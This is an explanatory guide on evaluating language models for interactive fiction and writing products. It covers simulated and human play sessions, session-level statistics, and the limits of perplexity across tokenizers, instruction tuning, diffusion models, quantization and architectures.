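The tester then checks four new facts at each of turns 10, 50 and 100. Each check should be a natural action that doesn't contain the answer, such as "I go back for the lantern" when the reply has to name the place. The facts should be new each time because a correct answer puts the fact back into the recent story, so a second check on the same fact would partly measure memory of the first. Where the software allows it, the tester should run the checks in a copy of the session so that they don't alter the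 main story.

The checkpoints test different abilities. With a 4,096-token window, AI Dungeon's division of the context leaves room for only about nine turns. A fact from turn 3 is still in the context at turn 10, so an error there comes from the model. By turn 50 the original wording is gone, and a correct answer depends on the summary, the stored memories and the notes. If a model gets 95% of facts right at turn 10 and 40% at turn 50, changing the memory system may help more than changing the model.

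Some checks should refer to events that never happened, such as "I take back the ring I gave the ferryman". The model may reasonably treat this as new information, since players are partly authors. But if the ferryman died at turn 20, the story should respond to the contradiction. Scripted and simulated players can run such checks easily.

At each checkpoint, human players also answer two questions: whether they are enjoying the story and whether they want to continue. Readers can rate the latest ten turns for pacing and consistency, if they have read the session up to that point. The tester should count the players who quit before the checkpoint as well. Suppose 100 people start with each of two models:

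| Result at turn 100 | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Players still in the game | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, share who want to continue | 70% | 85% |
| Players who want to continue, out of 100 | 56 | 34 |

Model K looks better among the remaining players because those who disliked it have already left, but Model J has more satisfied players in total. Meta's depth measure has the same weakness because it covers only active users, so the company also reports breadth.

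People can also compare two models within one conversation. At each turn, Meta's testers saw a reply from each model version, and the software continued with one at random, regardless of which they preferred. This keeps the history from favouring either version. But each model then continues text that both wrote, so the method can't show how well one model sustains a story over a hundred turns. It is suited to comparing individual replies, while a separate session for each model is better for judging memory, pacing and repetition.

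### How faithful simulated players are

Laban and colleagues checked several hundred simulated conversations by hand. Fewer than 5% contained errors by the simulated user or by the software that classified the model's replies, and fewer than 2% contained errors that put the tested model at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that the simulation delivered the instructions correctly, but it doesn't show that the simulated user behaved like a person. The researchers say the conversations aren't representative of real ones.

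They expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always eventually supplied enough information and rarely went off topic. Small error rates also add up over a long game. If a simulated player makes a mistake in 5% of five-turn conversations, and mistakes are equally likely at every turn, it will make at least one in 64% of 100-turn sessions.

Real players get bored, and some test the limits. When Bicking got bored with Hidden Door, he had his character choke another character to see something matter. A simulated player that politely followed every suggestion would have missed both his boredom and how oddly everyone then forgave him. People also adapt to a model. During the quiz part of HALIE, users gradually phrased fewer of their requests as questions and included the answer choices more often. A simulated player with fixed instructions may not adapt this way.

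*TextQuests* suggests that a simulated player, which is itself a model playing a text game, can misremember the story or start repeating its actions. If a session ends in a loop, the tester should check whether the player or the narrator started it. The simulated player should also keep a short record of the planted facts outside the conversation, so that its memory doesn't limit the test. Like a model judge, a simulated player may favour a candidate from its own developer.

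The best way to check the simulated players is to collect 20 or 30 human sessions with the same openings and compare the two groups on the length of actions, the share of turns with a retry and the turn at which players quit. The simulated players should also rank the candidate models in roughly the same order as people do. If they don't, they are still useful for finding crashes, loops and lost facts, but people should decide which game is better to play.

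### Count sessions rather than replies

Replies within one session resemble each other. They share an opening, a player and a history, and a story that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong for a while. Suppose a test has 40 sessions of 50 turns, and the correlation between the scores of two replies from the same session is 0.2. The formula for several judges of one pair applies here too, with 50 replies in place of the judges:

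$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2000}{1 + (50-1)\times 0.2} = \frac{2000}{10.8} \approx 185$$

The 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 185 independent ones. Doubling the number of sessions would double this effective number to 370, but lengthening the sessions would barely raise it. With 100 turns each, the same 40 sessions would give 4,000 replies but an effective number of only 192, and no session length could raise it above 200.

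Ignoring the dependence between replies in the same session makes chance differences look real. Suppose readers find 60% of one model's replies acceptable and 65% of the other's, with 40 sessions each. If all the replies were independent, the 5-point gap would be more than three times its standard error, and most testers would conclude that the second model is better. With the correct effective number of replies, the standard error is about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

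The simple remedy is to calculate one score per session, such as the share of acceptable replies, and compare the two sets of 40 scores. The spread of these scores shows how strongly replies within a session are correlated. If 60% of replies are acceptable, the standard deviation of the session scores would be about 7 points with independent replies and about 23 with a correlation of 0.2. If one person plays several sessions, the tester should first average that person's scores, as Meta averages each user's activity before comparing groups.

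At that spread, 40 sessions per model are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power takes about 82 sessions per model, and a 5-point difference takes about 325. If some openings are harder than others, using the same openings for both models and comparing the results opening by opening reduces the number of sessions needed.

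Readers don't have to rate every reply. If they rate five replies spread across each of the 40 sessions, the effective sample size is 111, which gives 60% of the information from rating every reply with a tenth of the ratings. Playing the sessions then takes the most time. At one minute per turn, 40 human sessions of 100 turns take about 67 hours for each model. Most testers will therefore need simulated players to reduce the candidates to two or three before people play.

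## Decide when perplexity is a good enough substitute

Evaluating a model with forty human sessions of a story game can take 67 hours, and a side-by-side test of short outputs takes hundreds of human judgments. A perplexity test requires no readers. One model from 2020 reached 14,700 tokens a second, and at that speed it takes 68 seconds to score a million tokens of human text. If perplexity leads to the same choice as the human tests, there is little reason to run them.

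### The case for perplexity

Developers train base models to lower the loss on the next token, and perplexity reports the same quantity on text the model hasn't seen. A drop in perplexity is therefore direct evidence that the model has learned something about text. Loss can also give steadier comparisons across model sizes than accuracy does. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models trained on 25 text collections to check whether the better of two collections at 150 million parameters was still better at a billion. The two sizes agreed on 77.0% of pairs using ordinary scores, such as accuracy, averaged over 30 benchmarks, and on 83.7% using the loss on each correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes.

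The gain was largest on tasks that small models can't do. On a set of hard mathematics problems, agreement rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Models that solve almost none of these problems still differ in the probability they assign to the right solutions, so their loss varies when their accuracy doesn't. But Heineman and colleagues compare each score only with the same score on a larger model, so their result shows that the loss is a reliable measurement, not that it measures what users care about.

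The best-known evidence on that second point comes from Meena, a Google chatbot described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Meena has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token of public social media conversations. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know", for example, usually makes sense but is rarely specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

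The researchers compared SSA with perplexity across many versions of Meena. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA when raters chatted freely with the models, and 94% when the models answered a fixed set of conversation openings. Those figures correspond to correlations of about −0.96 and −0.97, so versions with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA.

However, the versions shared their training data and differed in settings such as size and length of training. The ordinary average already ranks models correctly under these conditions. Perplexity also failed to reflect a large improvement in the same study. Better decoding settings and a rule against repeating earlier replies raised the best version's score from 72% to 79%, closing half the gap to the 86% that people scored, without changing the model's perplexity. Meena also dates from before instruction tuning became standard,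 so the correlation is weak evidence about current chat products.

### Predicting text and writing it

People are bad at next-token prediction, the task that perplexity measures. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence describe two experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In the first, 60 people read the start of a web document and guessed the next token, then saw the correct one and guessed the token after it. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 49% of the time, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant but one, who had made only 70 guesses. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses were right between 26% and 32% of the time.

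The second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so players saw the true next token beside one that GPT-2 had proposed and rated how much more likely one was than the other. From 1,640 ratings, the researchers estimated that people did worse than a transformer with only two layers. The estimate is rough because it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, the form allowed only 11 ratios, and the method can't distinguish people who are bad at predicting from people who are bad at stating probabilities.

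People still wrote far better than the small models that beat them at predicting the next token. Buck and colleagues explain that a model trained to imitate all human text has to use capacity on every clue to the next token, including details of word choice that readers never notice. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation. A given perplexity therefore doesn't correspond to a particular quality of writing. The result doesn't show that perplexity misranks two similar models, because both have to use capacity in the same way.

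#### A confident mistake with a low perplexity

A low perplexity can also accompany an output that is certain to be wrong. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a simple task in which a transformer reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and with high confidence.
2. Flip one bit. The two strings now differ in one place out of $N$.
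3. By an earlier theorem, transformers with the usual ways of encoding position respond almost identically to two inputs of the same length that end alike and differ in a small enough fraction of places. If $N$ is large enough, the model therefore still writes the original string.
4. The copy is wrong in one place. The loss there is large but limited, and all the other bits have a loss near zero. The average over $N$ bits shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

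Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives each bit of the original string a probability of 0.999. After the flip, 999 bits have a loss of 0.001 each, and the flipped one has a loss of 6.9. The average loss is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008, which is almost perfect, though the model never copies the string correctly under greedy decoding. The same mistake would raise the perplexity of a 20-bit string to 1.41, so perplexity makes it much harder to detect in long texts than in short ones.

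The proof scores each bit with the model's own earlier output as context, which isn't quite teacher forcing, and it shows only that such strings exist. Veličković and colleagues also tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, using strings of zeros that ended in a single one. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the final bit fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The curves were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early stop. Like the flipped bit, a wrong name in a 1,000-token chapter is one error averaged over many tokens.

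The same paper tests how often perplexity picks the wrong model. The researchers trained a small transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between log perplexity and the score for correct answers was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better answers. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was +0.31, so lower perplexity tended to go with worse answers. The checkpoint that gave the best answers on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities, because it was very confident and each mistake therefore raised its perplexity a lot.

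Too little confidence can also give the more accurate model a higher loss. When choosing between two answers, a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.632. A model that is right only 68% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.628, because its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

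### What a perplexity level doesn't foretell

In a 2021 debate about forecasting AI progress, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that people had not been able to tell from perplexity which abilities would appear. The loss on a standard collection of newspaper text had fallen fairly smoothly, but nobody had used that trend to predict that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The trend also could not explain why a loss of 0.80 bits per character made a model useful when 0.90 did not. Others replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to task performance, and pointed to the nearly straight line in the Meena study.

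The two positions are compatible because an average rating of chat replies depends on many small abilities and can rise smoothly as they improve. A single ability, such as keeping track of who holds the lantern, may be missing at one perplexity and present at another. If a product depends on one ability, its testers should test that ability directly.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argued for tests that a model can pass only by using the ability being tested. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. A base model has no comparable reason to show what it can do, because it is trained to predict how a text continues, including the mistakes the text's author would probably make. A prompt may therefore draw out much less than the model can do. nost recommended training the model further on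 the task, or putting it inside an agent that earns rewards by using the ability, and called this "ecological evaluation".

As evidence, he noted that GPT-3, prompted with solved examples, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on each task. Either GPT-3 had gained little from its size or the prompts had hidden most of what it could do. He published the essay as an unfinished draft and warned that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He added that a newer method, which finds a good prompt by training, already provided such a test for models of BERT's size.

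The essay is mostly about reasoning, and it distrusts judgments of whether a sample "sounds human". That objection has less force for a writing tool, because how the text reads to people is the goal. A direct test of success is to put the model into the tool and measure whether users keep its text, as the Storium study did.

### Where perplexities aren't comparable

#### Different tokenizers

Perplexity per token is unfair to models with different tokenizers, so researchers often report bits per byte instead, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. Many papers describe this score as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't, because it is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

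$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{byte}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{byte}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. If its vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, its loss is 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens that average 4.5 bytes each, its loss is 14.6 bits per token, or only 3.2 bits per byte. The second loss is much lower, though neither model has learned anything. On English web text, untrained models had the lowest loss per byte with about 24,000 tokens. The best vocabulary size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

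The problem remains after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with the same 24-layer design, trained on the same documents in the same order but with 85 different tokenizers. If lower bits per byte reliably went with higher scores, the correlation between them would be near −1. It was +0.02 on a grammar test, −0.30 on school mathematics, and in between on two programming tests. A separate analysis of multiple-choice questions suggests a reason. Part of the loss on a correct answer comes from predicting that the reply will be one of the listed options, and most of the difference between tokenizers was in that part, which accuracy doesn't measure.

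Bits per byte is still a fair measure of how well two models predict, or compress, the same text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once: being best only for the true distribution, treating identical predictions identically, and rating all untrained models equally. Bits per byte has the first two but not the third, so when loss curves for different tokenizers are close, their order may reflect the tokenizers more than the models.

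Perplexity is even less reliable for comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. A model can get a deceptively low score on a language it doesn't know because the loss is averaged over more units.

#### Instruction-tuned and closed models

Perplexity on web pages penalizes an instruction-tuned model for changes that its developers wanted. Scoring generated text with a fixed model doesn't solve this problem. When Macocco and colleagues did so, instruction-tuned models had higher perplexity than base models, because their outputs were usually shorter, with more varied words and more complex sentences. Neither score is therefore reliable for comparing a base model with its tuned version. Within a series of tuned versions, perplexity can show that something has changed, but not whether readers will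 like the change.

Testers often can't compute perplexity for a closed model, because they need the model's probability for every token of a text they supply. The service may return only the model's own text or the probabilities of a few top choices. Testers can score the outputs with an open model instead, but that measures generative perplexity, which gives better scores to predictable text.

#### Diffusion models

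Until recently, nobody could calculate an exact perplexity for most diffusion language models, so researchers either used generative perplexity or reported a bound, a number that the true loss can't exceed. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain that the bound describes a deployed model poorly because it equals the average loss when the model fills in the blanks in random order, while a real product usually starts with the blanks where the model is most confident.

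Their paper uses a newer method called DUEL, which scores human text in the order the product would generate it. At each step, the decoding rule picks a position based on the tokens revealed so far, and the scorer records the loss on the true token there, then reveals that token. This is teacher forcing in a different order, and it gives a proper probability for the whole text.

By the usual bound, a diffusion model needed 17.8 times the training computation of an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss. By DUEL, the same checkpoints needed 12.8 times as much. DUEL also reversed the ranking of two of the nine diffusion designs. A design that processed 16 tokens at a time with a separate encoder scored better by the bound than one that processed 8 tokens at a time without an encoder (9.8 against 10.1), but worse by DUEL (6.3 against 5.9). In this study, models with better likelihood generally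 had higher benchmark accuracy.

Even an exact likelihood doesn't reflect every setting of the product. *Speculative Refinement* (2026) points out that its likelihood scores for the diffusion model LLaDA don't change with the number of steps the model takes to write, although the quality of the generated answers depends heavily on that number. The small transformer Phi-2 beat LLaDA by 54.9% to 45.6% on a multiple-choice benchmark scored by likelihood, but their ranking on generated answers depended on the number of steps. A tester therefore has to include the number of steps in the sweep of decoding settings.

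### Check perplexity against judged quality

A tester who makes the same kind of decision often, such as choosing a checkpoint every week, can find out once whether perplexity is good enough and then rely on it for a while:

1. Collect six to ten models that differ in the way future candidates will differ. If the candidates will be quantized versions of one model, the set should consist of quantized versions too.
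2. Measure each model's perplexity on human text at the positions where the product writes.
3. Have judges compare each model's outputs with those of one fixed reference model, using the product's prompts and each model's best decoding settings.
4. Compare the two rankings, first for all the models and then for only those good enough to release.
5. Calculate how much quality the tester would have lost by choosing the model with the lowest perplexity.

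The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the results for six models are as follows:

| Model | Perplexity | Win rate against the reference | Rank by perplexity | Rank by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 11.0 | 58% | 1 | 2 |
| M2 | 11.4 | 60% | 2 | 1 |
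| M3 | 12.1 | 55% | 3 | 3 |
| M4 | 14.0 | 44% | 4 | 4 |
| M5 | 17.5 | 30% | 5 | 6 |
| M6 | 19.0 | 33% | 6 | 5 |

Four models are off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. If perplexity had no relation to quality, a correlation this high would occur only once in 60 times. But nobody would release M4, M5 or M6. Among the best three, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Chance alone would give a correlation at least this high half the time, because three of the six possible orders of three models do.

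The high correlation came from the large gap between good and bad models, which a tester would have noticed anyway. Published correlations have the same weakness if they cover models from very weak to very strong, as they often do in research papers. Heineman and colleagues count the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way, which makes the problem easier to see. In the example, the rankings agree on 13 of 15 pairs overall and on 2 of the 3 pairs among the best models. The pair of top models they disagree on is M1 and M2, which decides the choice.

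Whether this matters depends on how much win rate is lost. Choosing M1 by perplexity gives up two points. If wins against the reference translate directly into wins between the two models, readers would prefer M2 to M1 only about 52% of the time, and confirming that would take more than 4,500 judgments. Perplexity is good enough here if a two-point loss is acceptable. If M1 had scored 50%, it would fall behind M3, so the rank correlation among the six models could not stay the same, and choosing M1 would lose ten points.

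The tester can also use this data to choose a threshold. In both misordered pairs in the table, the perplexities are less than 9% apart, and every pair at least 10% apart is in the right order. The tester could rank models by perplexity when the gap is 10% or more and use judges when it is smaller. Six models are too few to fix such a threshold, so the tester should add each new judged comparison to the table and adjust the threshold accordingly.

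The check needs repeating when the model architecture, decoding rule, prompt length or kind of text changes. For example, a threshold that works for checkpoints of one transformer may not work for a recurrent model. The test text must also be new to every model, because a model that has seen it gets a low perplexity without being any better at writing. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) reports that about a fifth of its first evaluation set was in the training data, so the researchers switched to web pages from a later crawl.

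### Match the test to the decision

Perplexity works best for comparing checkpoints of one base model, because they share a tokenizer, a design and usually a training collection. Scores still fluctuate between checkpoints, by up to 1.7 points of accuracy on one benchmark in the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints made rankings more reliable. The tester should also use text like the product's, since the parity experiment went wrong when the test strings were longer than those in training.

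#### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The original model and its quantized versions share a tokenizer and nearly everything else, and perplexity usually ranks them correctly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared 34 pairs of quantization settings within four models. In 33 of them, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on trivia questions.

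Perplexity understated the size of the damage. At well-tuned settings, it rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10 to 23%. The lost answers were mostly rare facts. A model was six to eight times as likely to forget a fact that none of the other tested models knew as one they all knew. Forgetting rare facts has little effect on an average over running text. For example, if 2% of tokens depend on rare facts and their probabilities fall twentyfold, the average loss rises by 0.06 and perplexity by only 6%.

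*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found the same pattern with rare words, which small quantized models still used after they could no longer define them. Perplexity tracked the damage closely at the most aggressive setting, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across nine results. But models with the same change in perplexity could differ twelvefold in how many definitions they had lost, so no perplexity threshold would have caught the problem.

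Even perplexity's ranking of models can be wrong on some tasks. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models for finance, perplexity ranked the models correctly for classification but not for questions about numbers. The compression method GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all the number questions. A tester can therefore use perplexity to discard the worst settings, then test the remaining ones on the names, facts and rare words that the product needs.

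#### Architecture

New architectures are harder to judge by perplexity because their strengths can differ by position. Per-position loss and LongPPL help, but neither replaces testing the ability directly. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) tested Mamba, a recurrent design, and a transformer whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent text. Both had strong perplexity on books but struggled to find a fact planted far back in the input. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that long-context ability did not correlate with the loss in either pretraining or later training on longer texts. Adding retrieval also changes the architecture, and kNN-LM, which does this, cut perplexity by 15% without visibly improving the generated text.

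The test in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* is a practical one to copy for short continuations. It compares transformers, diffusion models and other designs on the first 64 tokens of web documents. A model judge compares the continuations and gives each model an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. The judged set has 200 documents, few enough for people to check part of the judge's work. The test compares the text each design writes, so their likelihoods don't need to be comparable.

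#### Product models

Perplexity is usually of little use to a company choosing among finished models, because the models have different tokenizers, are instruction-tuned and don't expose their token probabilities. The cheapest adequate test is to have their generated text judged. The table applies the same reasoning to each common decision.

| Decision | What perplexity can settle | Cheapest adequate test |
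|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of one base model | Usually the whole choice | Perplexity on text like the product's, at the positions where it writes, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints |
| Checkpoint during instruction or preference training | Very little | Side-by-side comparisons on the product's prompts, by a model judge that the tester has checked against people |
| Size within one model family | The order of the models, but not their variety | Perplexity, then several outputs per prompt to check for sameness |
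| Quantization level | The order of most settings, but not the size of the damage | Perplexity to drop the worst settings, then questions about rare facts and a side-by-side test against the original model |
| Architecture | Prediction at each position, if the tokenizers match | Per-position loss, then judged continuations for short outputs or a test of finding planted facts for long ones |
| Decoding rule | Nothing | An equal sweep of settings, with loop counts and paired ratings |
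| Product model for short outputs | Nothing, unless the candidates are close relatives | About 800 human judgments to detect a 55% preference, plus a count of distinct ideas per prompt |
| Product model for interactive fiction | Nothing, unless the candidates are close relatives | Simulated sessions to cut the list to two or three, then human sessions |
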